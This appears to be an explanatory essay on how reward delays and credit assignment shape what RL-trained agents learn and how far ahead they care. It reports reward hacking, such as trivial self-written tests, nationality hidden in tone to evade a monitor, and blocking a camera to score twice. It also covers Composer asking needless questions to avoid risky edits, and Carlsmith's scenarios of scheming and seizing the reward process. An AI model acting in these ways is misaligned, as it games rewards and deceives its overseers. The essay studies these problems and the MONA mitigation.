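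A plan can also contain many decisions made in advance, such as "if the customer hasn't replied by day 10, offer a discount". Everitt and colleagues note that a single-decision diagram can represent the choice of an entire policy for a Markov decision process. Reducing many actions to one in this way moves the difficulty into choosing that one action. Suppose the grocer picks one of four orders each morning for 21 mornings. There are 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion, possible fixed schedules. If the grocer instead writes a rule that responds to one of three stock levels each morning, there are 4⁶³, or about 8.5 × 10³⁷, possible rules.

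Committing to everything in advance also has a drawback. *MAS-Loop* (2026) adds a second model that revises a team of agents after observing it at work, and revising the team this way works better than designing it in one shot.

Representing the future is more useful to a policy in this case than in the other two, because a useful instruction for day 10 has to fit what is likely to have happened by then. But a standard template might be enough if all the campaigns are similar.

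### Stored payoffs or predictions

A sceptic could say that a one-step policy never needs to look ahead. To choose between the two sales emails, the agent only has to store the fact that the accurate one earned more. The reward already reflects three weeks of purchases and refunds, so the network needn't contain any information about them.

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It concerns how much someone could learn about an environment from an agent's choices alone. If the agent only has to be optimal at goals it must reach on the next step, its choices needn't reveal anything about the probabilities of what follows each action. The theorem depends on the number of steps, however long they are, so it applies even if that one step takes a month.

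Goals with several stages are different. For an agent that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on all goals of up to n stages, an observer can work out a transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent has only unavoidable failures on goals of up to 51 stages, the error for a probability of 50 percent is at most 10 percentage points. The agent's policy must contain a fairly accurate model of its environment.

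A single decision can also require a model if the agent has to do well in new conditions. For example, a table showing that 70 percent of similar bills pass doesn't help an agent decide how far to move its forecast when a committee gets a new chair. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied single decisions that don't affect the environment, as in the private forecast. They assumed that the agent chooses well after many different changes to its environment and knows what has changed. In almost all such problems, its choices are enough to reconstruct which facts cause which, and with what probabilities. The reconstruction is approximate if the agent is only nearly optimal. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to decisions that do affect the environment,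 such as published forecasts and plans.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming only that the agent does well on average, not on every task. The agent makes a one-off bet about what will happen after a given series of actions. If one side has an 80 percent chance of winning, picking the other side wins 20 percent of the time, a loss of 75 percent compared with the best choice. An agent whose average loss on such bets is 3 percent can therefore pick the wrong side at most 4 percent of the time. To do this across many bets, it must track the differences between situations that affect which side is more likely to win. Nayebi stresses that this applies only to differences the tasks test.

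The sceptic's argument holds for an agent with two emails and one kind of customer, but it weakens as situations and actions become more varied. A language model that writes each email afresh will rarely send the same one twice. It can't look up the reward for a new email, so it needs some way to predict the likely result from the text. It could still do this with a crude association, such as "short emails sell", without representing anything that happens between the email and the reward.

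The experiments are consistent with this. Si and colleagues trained on a single prompt for each task, which is close to ideal for storing answers. At the start of training on one task, 51 of the model's 128 ideas were versions of two stock suggestions, and by the end 119 were. Forecasting is closer to the opposite extreme because every question is new. Turtel and colleagues' model improved on questions from after its training period, so it can't simply have stored the answers. It may have learned to reason better about events or picked up general habits, such as avoiding extreme probabilities.

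Changing one link in the chain would help separate these possibilities. Suppose the sales agent reads a notice that the company no longer gives refunds. The exaggerated email now earns more, with 20 sales to 12. An agent that had only stored past payoffs would keep sending the accurate email until new results came in. If the agent switched as soon as it read the notice, that would be good evidence that it represents refunds as a consequence of its email. But an agent might also refuse to switch because it values honesty, so a fairer test would use two accurate emails that lead to different numbers of refunds.

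## How separate episodes can become one chain

Suppose the sales agent emails the same customer every Monday, and its trainers treat each email as a separate one-step problem. A pushy email brings in $50 that week. A helpful one brings in $40 but also raises the revenue from each of the next two emails by $8.

If the trainers reward each email with one week of the customer's spending, the pushy email earns $50 and the helpful one earns $40, so training favours the pushy one. If they count three weeks, that period includes two more emails. Ignoring what those emails would have earned anyway, the helpful one is now worth $40 + $8 + $8 = $56, so training favours it instead. The trainers only waited longer before adding up the money, but each reward now depends on three of the agent's decisions instead of one.

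### Three conditions

A longer wait lengthens the chain in this way when three things are true:

1. The agent keeps acting during the wait.
2. Its later actions affect the outcome that is still pending.
3. The update gives the earlier action credit for what the later ones achieve.

Suppose the agent sends each customer only one email. The helpful email then has no later emails to improve, so it is worth $40 however long the trainers wait, and the chain has length one.

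An agent may work on other things while it waits for an outcome. A forecaster that answers a new three-week question every day has about 21 forecasts pending at any time, but no forecast affects the event that another predicts, so they form 21 chains of one action each. Emails to different customers are also separate chains, unless the customers talk to each other and an email to one leads another to ask for a refund.

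Finally, suppose the agent keeps emailing the same customer, but the trainers credit each email only with what the customer spends before the next one. A helpful email also makes later emails more profitable, but the trainers credit that extra money to the later emails. Training therefore favours pushy emails, which earn $50 a week, although an agent that was always helpful would soon earn $56 a week.

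Whether two actions share state is a separate question from whether they share credit. They share state if one changes the situation in which the other is taken, and they share credit if the update for one depends on rewards that the other helped produce.

| | Separate credit | Shared credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate state** | Daily forecasts of unrelated events | Messages to 21 customers, scored on total sales |
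| **Shared state** | Weekly emails to one customer, each scored on one week's spending | The same emails, each scored on three weeks' spending |

Only in the bottom right-hand case does training reward the agent for preparing the ground for its own later decisions.

### The episode on paper and the span that training rewards

The trainers in this example would probably call each email an episode. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode, meaning a natural-seeming stretch of time with a reward at the end. But when the reward for each email counts three weeks of spending, the incentivized episode lasts three weeks. People tend to assume instead that training can't reward anything beyond the intuitive episode, perhaps because the environment resets afterwards or because they see no way for one episode to affect another.

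Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that each day can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Over 100 days, always giving earns a total of 990, compared with 100 for always taking. The question is whether training will teach the agent to give if each day is a separate episode.

The answer depends on which rewards the algorithm uses to update which actions. Carlsmith's understanding is that, for some common algorithms, we can't conclude yes just because training lasts for all 100 days and giving leads to far more reward.

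### Taking and giving

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with smaller stakes. In their version, giving costs the agent 0.5 now and adds 1 to its reward in the next round. These are the rewards:

| | Take now | Give now |
|---|---|---|
| **Took last round** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Gave last round** | +0.5 | 0 |

Taking always scores 0.5 more than giving in the current round, but an agent averages −0.5 if it always takes and 0 if it always gives. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the learner was supposed to maximize only the current round's reward. They counted giving as a failure because it meant training was less short-sighted than intended.

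The simplest learner used REINFORCE, the basic form of the policy gradient. Its policy was a single number that set the probability of taking, and it learned to take. The agent doesn't observe its previous action, so its current choice is independent of that action, and the bonus for having given is equally likely whether it now gives or takes. The bonus therefore raises the average reward for both actions equally, and taking still earns 0.5 more. Giving gets no credit for the bonus it earns, because with a discount factor of 0 an action's update doesn't include the next round's reward.

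The researchers also tried Q-learning, which in this setting keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. The agent chooses at random 10 percent of the time and otherwise picks the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to give most of the time.

Here the agent tends to repeat the action it currently favours, so its current action is usually the same as its last one. Taking therefore usually earns −0.5 and giving usually earns 0. An occasional take during a stretch of giving earns +0.5, which raises the average for taking. But if the agent then switches to taking, its next few takes earn −0.5 each and the average falls again. In the runs that ended in giving, both averages stayed near −0.07. In the others, taking settled at about −0.45 and giving at about −0.92, so the agent kept taking.

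This result is fragile because it required a special starting point, with one artificial memory of a bad result from taking and a first round that began as if the agent had just given. The agent always learned to take without these conditions, but when they were in place, it kept giving even when the runs were extended from 3,000 rounds to 50,000.

The third method was population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. Each learner played against its own past and used REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0. Every T rounds, the method replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, ranked by reward in the most recent round. Giving became common when populations were large and T was small.

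REINFORCE still pushed each learner towards taking, but the selection step compared whole learners. A learner that had been giving entered the last round with a bonus from the round before, so selection favoured it. A larger population is more likely to contain an exceptional giver, and shorter intervals between selection steps let selection act against the gradient more often.

Selection favoured giving even when T was 1 and the interval contained no earlier round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same correlation as in Q-learning, since a learner that gives now probably gave last time too. In their example, five learners all give and score 0. If one switches to taking, it scores +0.5 once and the selection step copies it. A round later it scores −0.5, below the learners that still give, so taking does not spread easily. To check this, they replaced the selection step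 with a second REINFORCE loop that maximised total reward over the last T rounds. That loop produced giving only when T was above 1, as expected if its effect came only from counting reward over more than one round.

The researchers' remedy was context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner collects the bonus. This removes the shared state that linked a learner's own actions. Giving fell nearly to the level seen without selection, except that with 10 learners and T = 1, some learners gave as much as 20 percent of the time.

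Context swapping didn't work in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender, where the articles shown changed both what users liked and which users came back. The recommenders were trained only to predict clicks. Selecting the most accurate of 20 recommenders every 10 steps made accuracy rise faster, but it also made the audience change faster. Above 60 percent accuracy, recommenders that had gone through selection changed their audience more than equally accurate ones that hadn't.

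A company adds a similar loop when it tests several versions of a model on real users and builds on the most successful one, even if each version trains only on immediate rewards. Carlsmith notes that such outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradients. A selection step makes one comparison per interval, whereas a gradient can use the result of every action.

### A coding model that learned from its users

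Cursor, a coding tool now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), trained its Composer model while people were using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that in each training cycle, Cursor collected billions of tokens of interactions, turned users' reactions into rewards, updated the model and tested the new version for regressions. A cycle took about five hours.

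Most tasks were short enough for feedback to arrive within an hour of a suggested edit, so nearly all the data came from the version in training. This avoided most of the stale-record problems described earlier. In a live comparison between versions, the rate at which edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent and the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

Composer's actions shared a lot of state. Its morning edits were part of the code it worked on in the afternoon, and a user annoyed by one answer probably had less patience with the next. But the actions would have shared much less credit if each reward reflected only the user's reaction within the hour. A tidy edit would have earned nothing extra for making the next week's work easier. Retraining every five hours didn't change this, because more frequent updates don't make each reward cover a longer period.

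In one of Composer's failures, the two actions that shared state were asking the user a question and making the edit that followed. Part of the model's reward came from its edits, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The rate of editing would have dropped sharply if the engineers hadn't noticed and changed the reward. If training had also credited each question with the quality of the later edit, the model would probably have gained less by asking pointless questions.

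Jackson and colleagues expected future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge finished work. The delay before feedback and the chain of actions behind it would grow together. If the model made 100 tool calls over six hours and received one reaction at the end, that reaction would have to serve as the reward for all 100.

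A task that lasted a whole day could also span four or five releases. If Cursor switched to each new version during the task, an early action by one version would get credit for what a later version did with it. Training would still reward early actions for setting up later ones, even though different versions of the policy took them.

The chain could also span separate tasks. Suppose the reward depended on whether an edit was still in the code a month later. Composer would probably have changed the same files several times by then, so its later work would help determine the reward for its earlier work. All three conditions would hold, even if Cursor still counted each request as a separate episode. Jackson and colleagues mention lasting edits only as a finding from the live comparison and don't give the period they used.

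### Training on what users keep

A model can also learn from its users without anybody setting up a reward. People ask it for code or text, keep what works and post some of it online, and the developer trains the next model on what they posted. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove that this process acts as an outer loop of reinforcement learning.

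If each output y gets a reward of 1 when users keep it and 0 when they discard it, discarded outputs contribute nothing to the one-step policy gradient, and each kept output contributes ∇ log π_θ(y | x), where x is the prompt. This is the same direction as ordinary training to imitate the kept outputs. The equivalence also holds for training sets that include outputs from earlier models, provided the formula applies the usual weighting to those outputs.

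In their experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters attempted 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds: rearranging blocks, directing Mars rovers and pushing boxes around a warehouse. A program stood in for the users and kept only valid solutions, choosing the shortest if a puzzle had several. The researchers trained the next model on these solutions and repeated the process. After five generations, the average number of solved puzzles had risen by 196 percent for both blocks and boxes and by 401 percent for rovers. Most of the original model's block plans had no more than 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

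Each of those longer plans was for a single puzzle. Every puzzle started afresh and the program judged each solution on its own, so the puzzles shared no state or credit. The fifth model benefited from the first model's successes, but no update rewarded the first model's solutions for helping the fifth. So a loop that runs over several generations of models can still consist of separate one-reply problems.

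Real deployments share more state than this. Suppose a chatbot's flattering answers give users a taste for flattery, so that they keep more flattering answers next year. This year's answers then affect which answers succeed next year, but they get no credit for that success if users decide what to keep straight away. Earlier outputs could get some credit if the selection came later, for example if the developer trained only on code still in use after a year, and its models had been maintaining that code in the meantime.

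Corrêa and colleagues warn that the reward implied by users' choices is hard to control, because nobody writes it down, and could work against a model's safety training. This concern doesn't depend on a long chain. Biases in what people keep could also build up from one generation to the next.

### Notes and customer accounts

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) studies agents that attempt the same task several times. The environment resets before each attempt, but the agent keeps a transcript of all its earlier attempts, so what it tries in the first can help it in the fifth. A failed but informative first attempt can get credit for later successes if trainers add up the rewards from all the attempts, but not if they score each attempt alone.

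Composer's training on long tasks included both kinds of sharing. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, explain that the model paused whenever its working text reached a set length, wrote a summary and continued from that. Training applied the final reward to everything the model had written, including the summaries, so a summary that left out something important also received the low reward if the task later failed.

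The trained model's summaries used a fifth as many tokens as summaries written under long, carefully worded instructions, and had half as many errors caused by shortening the text. In one task, getting the game *Doom* to run on a simulated processor, the model worked for 170 turns and condensed more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. If the trainers had treated each stretch between summaries as an episode with its own reward, training would have done little to encourage good summaries.

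Customer accounts carry state from one episode to the next even when the agent keeps no notes, as in the wholesale business that Bansal and colleagues simulated. How much credit the agent's decisions share depends on what the trainers count in the reward. If an agent sends a customer one email a week, a reward based on that customer's spending over the following year covers about 52 emails. Switching from weekly sales to the yearly value of each account therefore gives every email credit for what about 51 later ones achieve, though the company may think of the switch as a better measurement.

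Whether separate episodes form one chain also depends on how answers are compared. Under GRPO, all the answers in a group start from the same notes and account history, so any advantage inherited from earlier actions cancels out. This prevents the kind of correlation that led Q-learning to give. A live system usually can't make the same comparison, because a customer can receive only one version of each email.

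### MONA

Trainers may want an agent that prepares for later steps but doesn't learn long strategies that nobody understands. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent's actions still affect one another, but the training update no longer credits an action with what later actions achieve.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

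r(s, a) + V(s′)

where V(s′) is the reward the agent can expect from later steps. MONA replaces this with

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what happens next.

On Monday, the grocer can make $30 by spending everything, or $20 by saving $100 for Wednesday, when buying well earns $25 and buying badly loses $15. An overseer who thinks the grocer will buy well 80 percent of the time values saving at 20 + 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 15 = $37, so MONA teaches the grocer to save. If the grocer actually buys well only half the time, saving is worth $25 on average, and ordinary training on the final profit would teach it to spend. Under MONA, the agent can learn to prepare for Wednesday, but errors in the overseer's estimate also affect what it learns.

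MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in an unwanted way by taking two or more steps that only work in combination. Farquhar and colleagues use the control incentives described in the previous section to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

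"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards at each step. In one setting, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second reward easy to earn. It scored well in training but badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA model scored lower in training but wrote better programs.

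In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right answer only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model showed no such drop and performed about as well as possible without using nationality.

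The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. According to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the published data show cheating in 91.5 percent of cases under ordinary PPO training and in none under MONA, where the agent did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time.

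The protection works only if the approval doesn't depend on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried letting a frozen model make the decision from the trained model's summary, then using the score of the result as the approval. The model in training soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summary. As with the sales agent's campaign plan, the reward still depended on what the frozen model did with the agent's work.

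MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that simply returned the expected answer to each test. The steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge, and a three-week campaign plan treated as one step might be too large.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. The researchers thought this drawback outweighed the benefits for the systems of early 2025, because they expected developers to be able to detect and fix those systems' failures. They proposed MONA for much more capable systems.

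A compromise is to credit each action with the rewards from a limited number of later steps and use the overseer's approval for the rest. In the grid task, counting more steps generally improved performance, especially when the overseer's judgements were unreliable, but it also made cheating more likely.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid task with a trained model. This model estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and subtracted the chance that it would lead to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes the poor performance to undertraining. Because the agent rarely pushed one box into the hole, it also had little chance to discover how to push in two, so the absence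 of cheating is weak evidence that the trained overseer would prevent it.

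## When training changes how far ahead a model cares

A reward measures what a model does, and models can do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose the sales agent has to choose between two draft emails for each of 1,000 customers. It scores 1 for picking the draft that earns more over 21 days, after refunds, and 0 for picking the other. At least four policies could do well:

| Policy | Which draft it picks | Score out of 1,000 |
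|---|---|---|
| Stored habit | The shorter one | 970 |
| Early sign | The one that will get more replies by the next day | 980 |
| The outcome itself | The one that will earn more over 21 days | 1,000 |
| Something later still | The one that will earn more over five years | 995 |

These scores are invented, on the assumption that each policy predicts its own target perfectly. The habit ignores consequences and the last policy looks five years ahead, yet their scores differ by only 25 points in 1,000. Nobody could tell from the three-week delay which of the four policies training had produced.

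*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why such near-ties are likely. On this account, training strengthens any pattern inside a network that leads to well-rewarded behaviour, whatever the pattern is aimed at. A model would do well if it wanted reward, if it wanted something years away and treated good scores as a way to stay in use until then, or if it had a collection of narrow drives that each worked in one setting. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that the best-scoring patterns all motivate the same behaviour in training.

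Other influences then help determine which of them the model ends up with. The model starts with tendencies it learned by imitating text. Training may also favour simplicity, which makes a single general goal more likely, or speed, which makes habits more likely because they require no reasoning about consequences. A motive that reduces reward somewhat can also survive, because training rarely continues until the score is perfect.

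Training on varied tasks probably makes an agent less likely to rely on habits. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model where each attempt at a task relies either on reasoning about how the trainers will score it or on a skill specific to that task. If the general reasoning starts with an advantage and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills, it eventually dominates as the trainers add more kinds of task, even if it was rare at first. The post calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic. Still, reasoning about refunds might spread in a similar way if the agent also had to sell insurance and roof repairs, where picking the shorter draft might not work.

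### Twenty cases in 1,000

The policy that goes by replies and the one that goes by earnings choose the same draft for 980 customers. Only the other 20 give training any reason to prefer earnings. If q is the chance that the model goes by earnings when the two disagree, its average score is

0.98 + 0.02q

Learning to consider what happens after the replies is therefore worth at most 2 percentage points. If the two disagreed for 200 customers, it would be worth 20 points, and the pressure to learn it would be ten times as strong.

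In practice, the model may learn from even fewer cases. With 32 customers in a batch, about 52 percent of batches contain no disagreement. GRPO also learns only from differences between answers to the same question. If the model currently chooses by earnings in 5 percent of disagreements, a group of four answers will include both choices only about 19 percent of the time. In one pass through the 1,000 customers, the model would learn about the difference from about four of them.

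The size of each loss matters as well as the number of cases. Suppose the reward is in dollars, and a wrong choice costs $1,000 for each of the 20 customers whose replies and earnings disagree, but $10 for each of the other 980. The 20 customers then account for $20,000 of possible losses, compared with $9,800 for the rest.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a general result of this kind. Goal misgeneralization is when a model stays capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so going to that corner earns almost as much reward as looking for the cheese. Let α be the share of training cases in which the wrong goal costs reward, and let ε be how far below the best possible score a policy can fall and still count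 as good enough. With scores between 0 and 1, if α ≤ ε, some good-enough policy will pursue the wrong goal after training.

For the sales agent, α is 0.02, so training that accepts any score within 2 points of perfect could leave it pursuing replies instead of earnings. In a market where replies and earnings disagreed for 900 customers in 1,000, its score would fall to 100. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, standard training on random mazes did produce policies that pursued the wrong goal. Methods that seek out the mazes where the policy falls furthest short were more robust, but they also sometimes failed.

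Language-model agents can also respond to an early sign that is no longer useful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in a grid where it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key still influenced the agent's behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a simple environment in which a similar mistake, valuing the means to a goal for their own sake, leads an agent to bring about very bad outcomes.

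### What should lengthen the horizon

Training has good reason to move a model from early signs to the late outcome if four conditions hold together.

The late outcome has to contain information that the early signs lack. The exaggerated email was ahead after seven days but behind after 21, so the last two weeks changed which email was best. This condition depends on delay only up to a point, because waiting until day 60 adds nothing if every refund arrives by day 21. The condition fails if an early sign, such as a learned predictor's output, already predicts refunds perfectly. It doesn't depend on the number of actions, since a single email can lead to late refunds.

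Training also has to include cases where the early sign and the outcome conflict, and these cases have to be common enough or affect reward enough to matter. This requirement doesn't depend on the delay or on how many of the agent's own actions lead to the outcome. Trainers can add such cases by choosing different customers.

For training to change how far ahead a model cares, credit has to reach the responsible action, and whether it does depends mainly on chain length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* mentions an experiment where agents given only sparse feedback settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. That sounds more like a stored habit than concern for an outcome, so a longer chain could leave a model with a shorter motivational horizon. The update must also credit the action with its later results, which MONA is designed to prevent.

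Finally, the model has to be able to predict that far ahead. Suppose it can predict replies perfectly, but its forecasts of 21-day earnings pick the right draft for only 900 customers. Going by those forecasts alone would score 900, while going by replies would score 980. A model that cared about earnings could use the expected replies as evidence, but then it would act just like a model that cared about replies. This condition depends on both delay and chain length, because distant outcomes are usually harder to predict and a long chain also requires the model to predict its own later decisions.

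The relevant delay is the time between the action and the outcome, even if the trainers later read both from an archive. By the replay test, the time the trainers spend waiting does not add to this delay.

### Carlsmith on longer episodes

These conditions could extend a model's horizon to day 21, but they give it no reason to care about the next five years. Carlsmith argues that longer episodes make a model somewhat more likely to develop a goal that extends beyond the incentivized episode. He is concerned because scheming, which means performing well in training in order to gain power later, requires such a goal.

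His most concrete reason is that a schemer probably needs suitable beliefs, habits of attention and ways of reasoning about the future, as well as a long-term goal. A model trained on month-long consequences would have more of these, because it would be used to thinking about distant effects and better at predicting them. More speculatively, it might also think more about events after the month ends, and its goals could then come to include them.

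Carlsmith also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about the next month or year is more likely to drop the time limit altogether than one trained to care about the next five minutes. He says it isn't clear how to justify this, and he doubts that simplicity helps, because "five minutes" isn't obviously a simpler idea than "a month".

A longer episode can add risk even if the model cares only about what happens within it. According to Carlsmith, a model that wants only this month's reward has an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if doing so will increase its reward within the month.

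Researchers measure episodes differently, which makes it less clear how much this risk depends on delay. Carlsmith measures them in calendar time. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. An email scored after three weeks is a three-week episode by the first definition and a one-action episode by the second. Redwood argues that disempowering humans is a good way to get reward only if the episode contains enough actions to do it, or if the model colludes across episodes. Carlsmith's reasons mostly concern predicting consequences, which even a single email can require. Rewarding one action after a long delay might therefore teach a model to think a month ahead without teaching it to act throughout that month.

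The opposing view is that training does not directly push a model to care about anything after the episode ends. Carlsmith presents this as the main reason to doubt that long-term goals will arise naturally, and he thinks it applies equally to five-minute and year-long episodes. Training also penalizes such goals when they interfere with the task. In his example, a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem but spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. The model gets a low score even if the letter makes a solution more likely in the long run.

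Trainers can strengthen this pressure by offering a model fewer gold coins now in exchange for more later, and penalizing it for accepting. The method works best before the model understands that it is in training, because a schemer that understands this might turn down the later coins to hide its goal.

Without such deliberate tests, the penalty may be small. The five-year policy in the table at the start of this section loses only five cases in 1,000, so the pressure against it is a quarter as strong as the pressure to look past replies. Training doesn't directly support that policy, but it might not remove it.

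*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* makes a similar argument about models that want reward for its own sake. Such a model might want reward only in its current episode or for every copy of itself. If episodes don't affect each other, training may do little to separate the two. But if one episode rewards the model for admitting that it cheated in another, a model that covers for its earlier self scores worse. For near-future systems of this kind, the post gives subjective estimates of 55 percent for models that care only about the current episode, 25 percent for models that care about other episodes and strategically protect that goal, and 20 percent for models that care about other episodes without protecting that goal.

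### Quick scores for distant results

A model could also acquire long-term goals from immediate rewards, if managers reward its decisions for their predicted results. A company that wants an agent to maximize profit over the next year might train it this way, because waiting a year for each reward would allow very few rounds of training. If the managers judge well, caring about next year's profit may be an excellent way for the agent to earn high rewards.

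Carlsmith says this could be seen as deliberate goal misgeneralization. The reward never depends on next year's actual profit, but the trainers hope that the model will care about it anyway. They might instead get a model that cares about the managers' opinions. If the managers were good enough, both motives would lead to the same decisions, so the trainers couldn't tell from the scores which one the model had.

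Carlsmith thinks long-term goals created this way carry a risk of scheming. The model can learn to look beyond the end of the episode, because how far ahead it looks depends on how far ahead the evaluators look. Their judgements are also likely to be less informative than real results. Managers might see that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to other people. A reward based on actual results after three years could reflect that harm. Waiting for real outcomes may therefore be safer, because it can rule out some harmful goals that a forecast would let through.

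Developers already train models with distant consequences in mind. Carlsmith points out that a lab training a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. The training may involve only short conversations.

But a long-term task doesn't always require a model with a long-term goal. Carlsmith imagines someone using a model to help them make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. The model cares only about getting its next suggestion approved. If the person can recognise good suggestions that they couldn't come up with themselves, the model's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the money. This works only if the person is hard to fool and the model can't seize control of the approval process.

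### Long-term goals from other sources

A model can come to care about the distant future for reasons that have little to do with when its reward arrives. For example, goals may have no time limit unless something adds one. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may just want the problem solved, and Carlsmith sees no reason why that desire must end after five minutes. "Earn money" also seems a simpler goal than "earn money by day 21". But a goal can be short-term without mentioning time. A model that cares only whether its answer is honest has no interest in what happens afterwards.

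Carlsmith also notes that models may measure time in something other than days, such as tokens, clicks or simulation steps, which might be the natural units during training. A model might learn to finish a task within 100 clicks, which could take a minute in a simulator or a month in an office where each click needs approval. If models count this way, the number of steps in training would shape their horizon more than the calendar delay does.

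A model might also learn to care about the distant future by imitating human writing, in which people discuss retirement savings and their grandchildren's future. *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, a sceptical forum post, lists human-written training text as a possible source of such goals. It rejects instrumental convergence as a source, arguing that a model has no reason to keep pursuing a means once it has achieved the end. That objection works for goals that can be finished, but not for a goal such as maximizing profit, which can always be pursued further.

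A model might also come to care about the more distant future by reflecting on its goals. Carlsmith compares this to humans, some of whom care about what happens in a trillion years even though evolution never selected them for their effects on that future. He is wary of relying on the comparison, since plenty of reflective people choose short-term goals. Redwood Research suggests that when a model has both short-term and long-term goals, the long-term ones are somewhat likely to prevail, because short-term goals give the model less reason to preserve them.

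Any of these routes could give a long horizon to a model trained entirely on quick rewards. So if a model trained on 90-day outcomes cares about the next decade, that alone doesn't show that the 90-day delay was the cause.

### What researchers have measured

Most measurements of time preference in language models use choices between money now and more money later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 immediately or varying amounts after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward after time t keeps a fraction of its value equal to

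1 / (1 + kt)

A curve with this shape still falls steeply when k is large, so the shape alone doesn't justify the paper's inference that large models give considerable weight to the future.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found values of the discount rate k three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013 per day. At the models' rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $88 to $95 now, compared with about $72 at the human rate.

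These preferences aren't very stable. In *Temporal Preference Concepts*, step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) that prompts encouraging a focus on the future led two reasoning models to choose later rewards. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices didn't follow the expected pattern, in which a shorter wait or a larger premium makes the later reward more attractive.

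Some models also fail to take a deadline into account when choosing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, and set deadlines that only the six-month option could meet. Their main model, which has 4 billion parameters, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, largely because of the order in which the options appeared. Several frontier models chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases.

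Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed a model's time preference by steering its internal activity. They compared that activity on short-term and long-term answers, then added or subtracted the difference while the model answered new questions. Without steering, a later reward had to be about 2.7 times as large as an immediate one for the model to choose it, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. Strong steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.3, and strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.1. The difference between the two kinds of answer may also reflect related features, such as how abstract an answer is.

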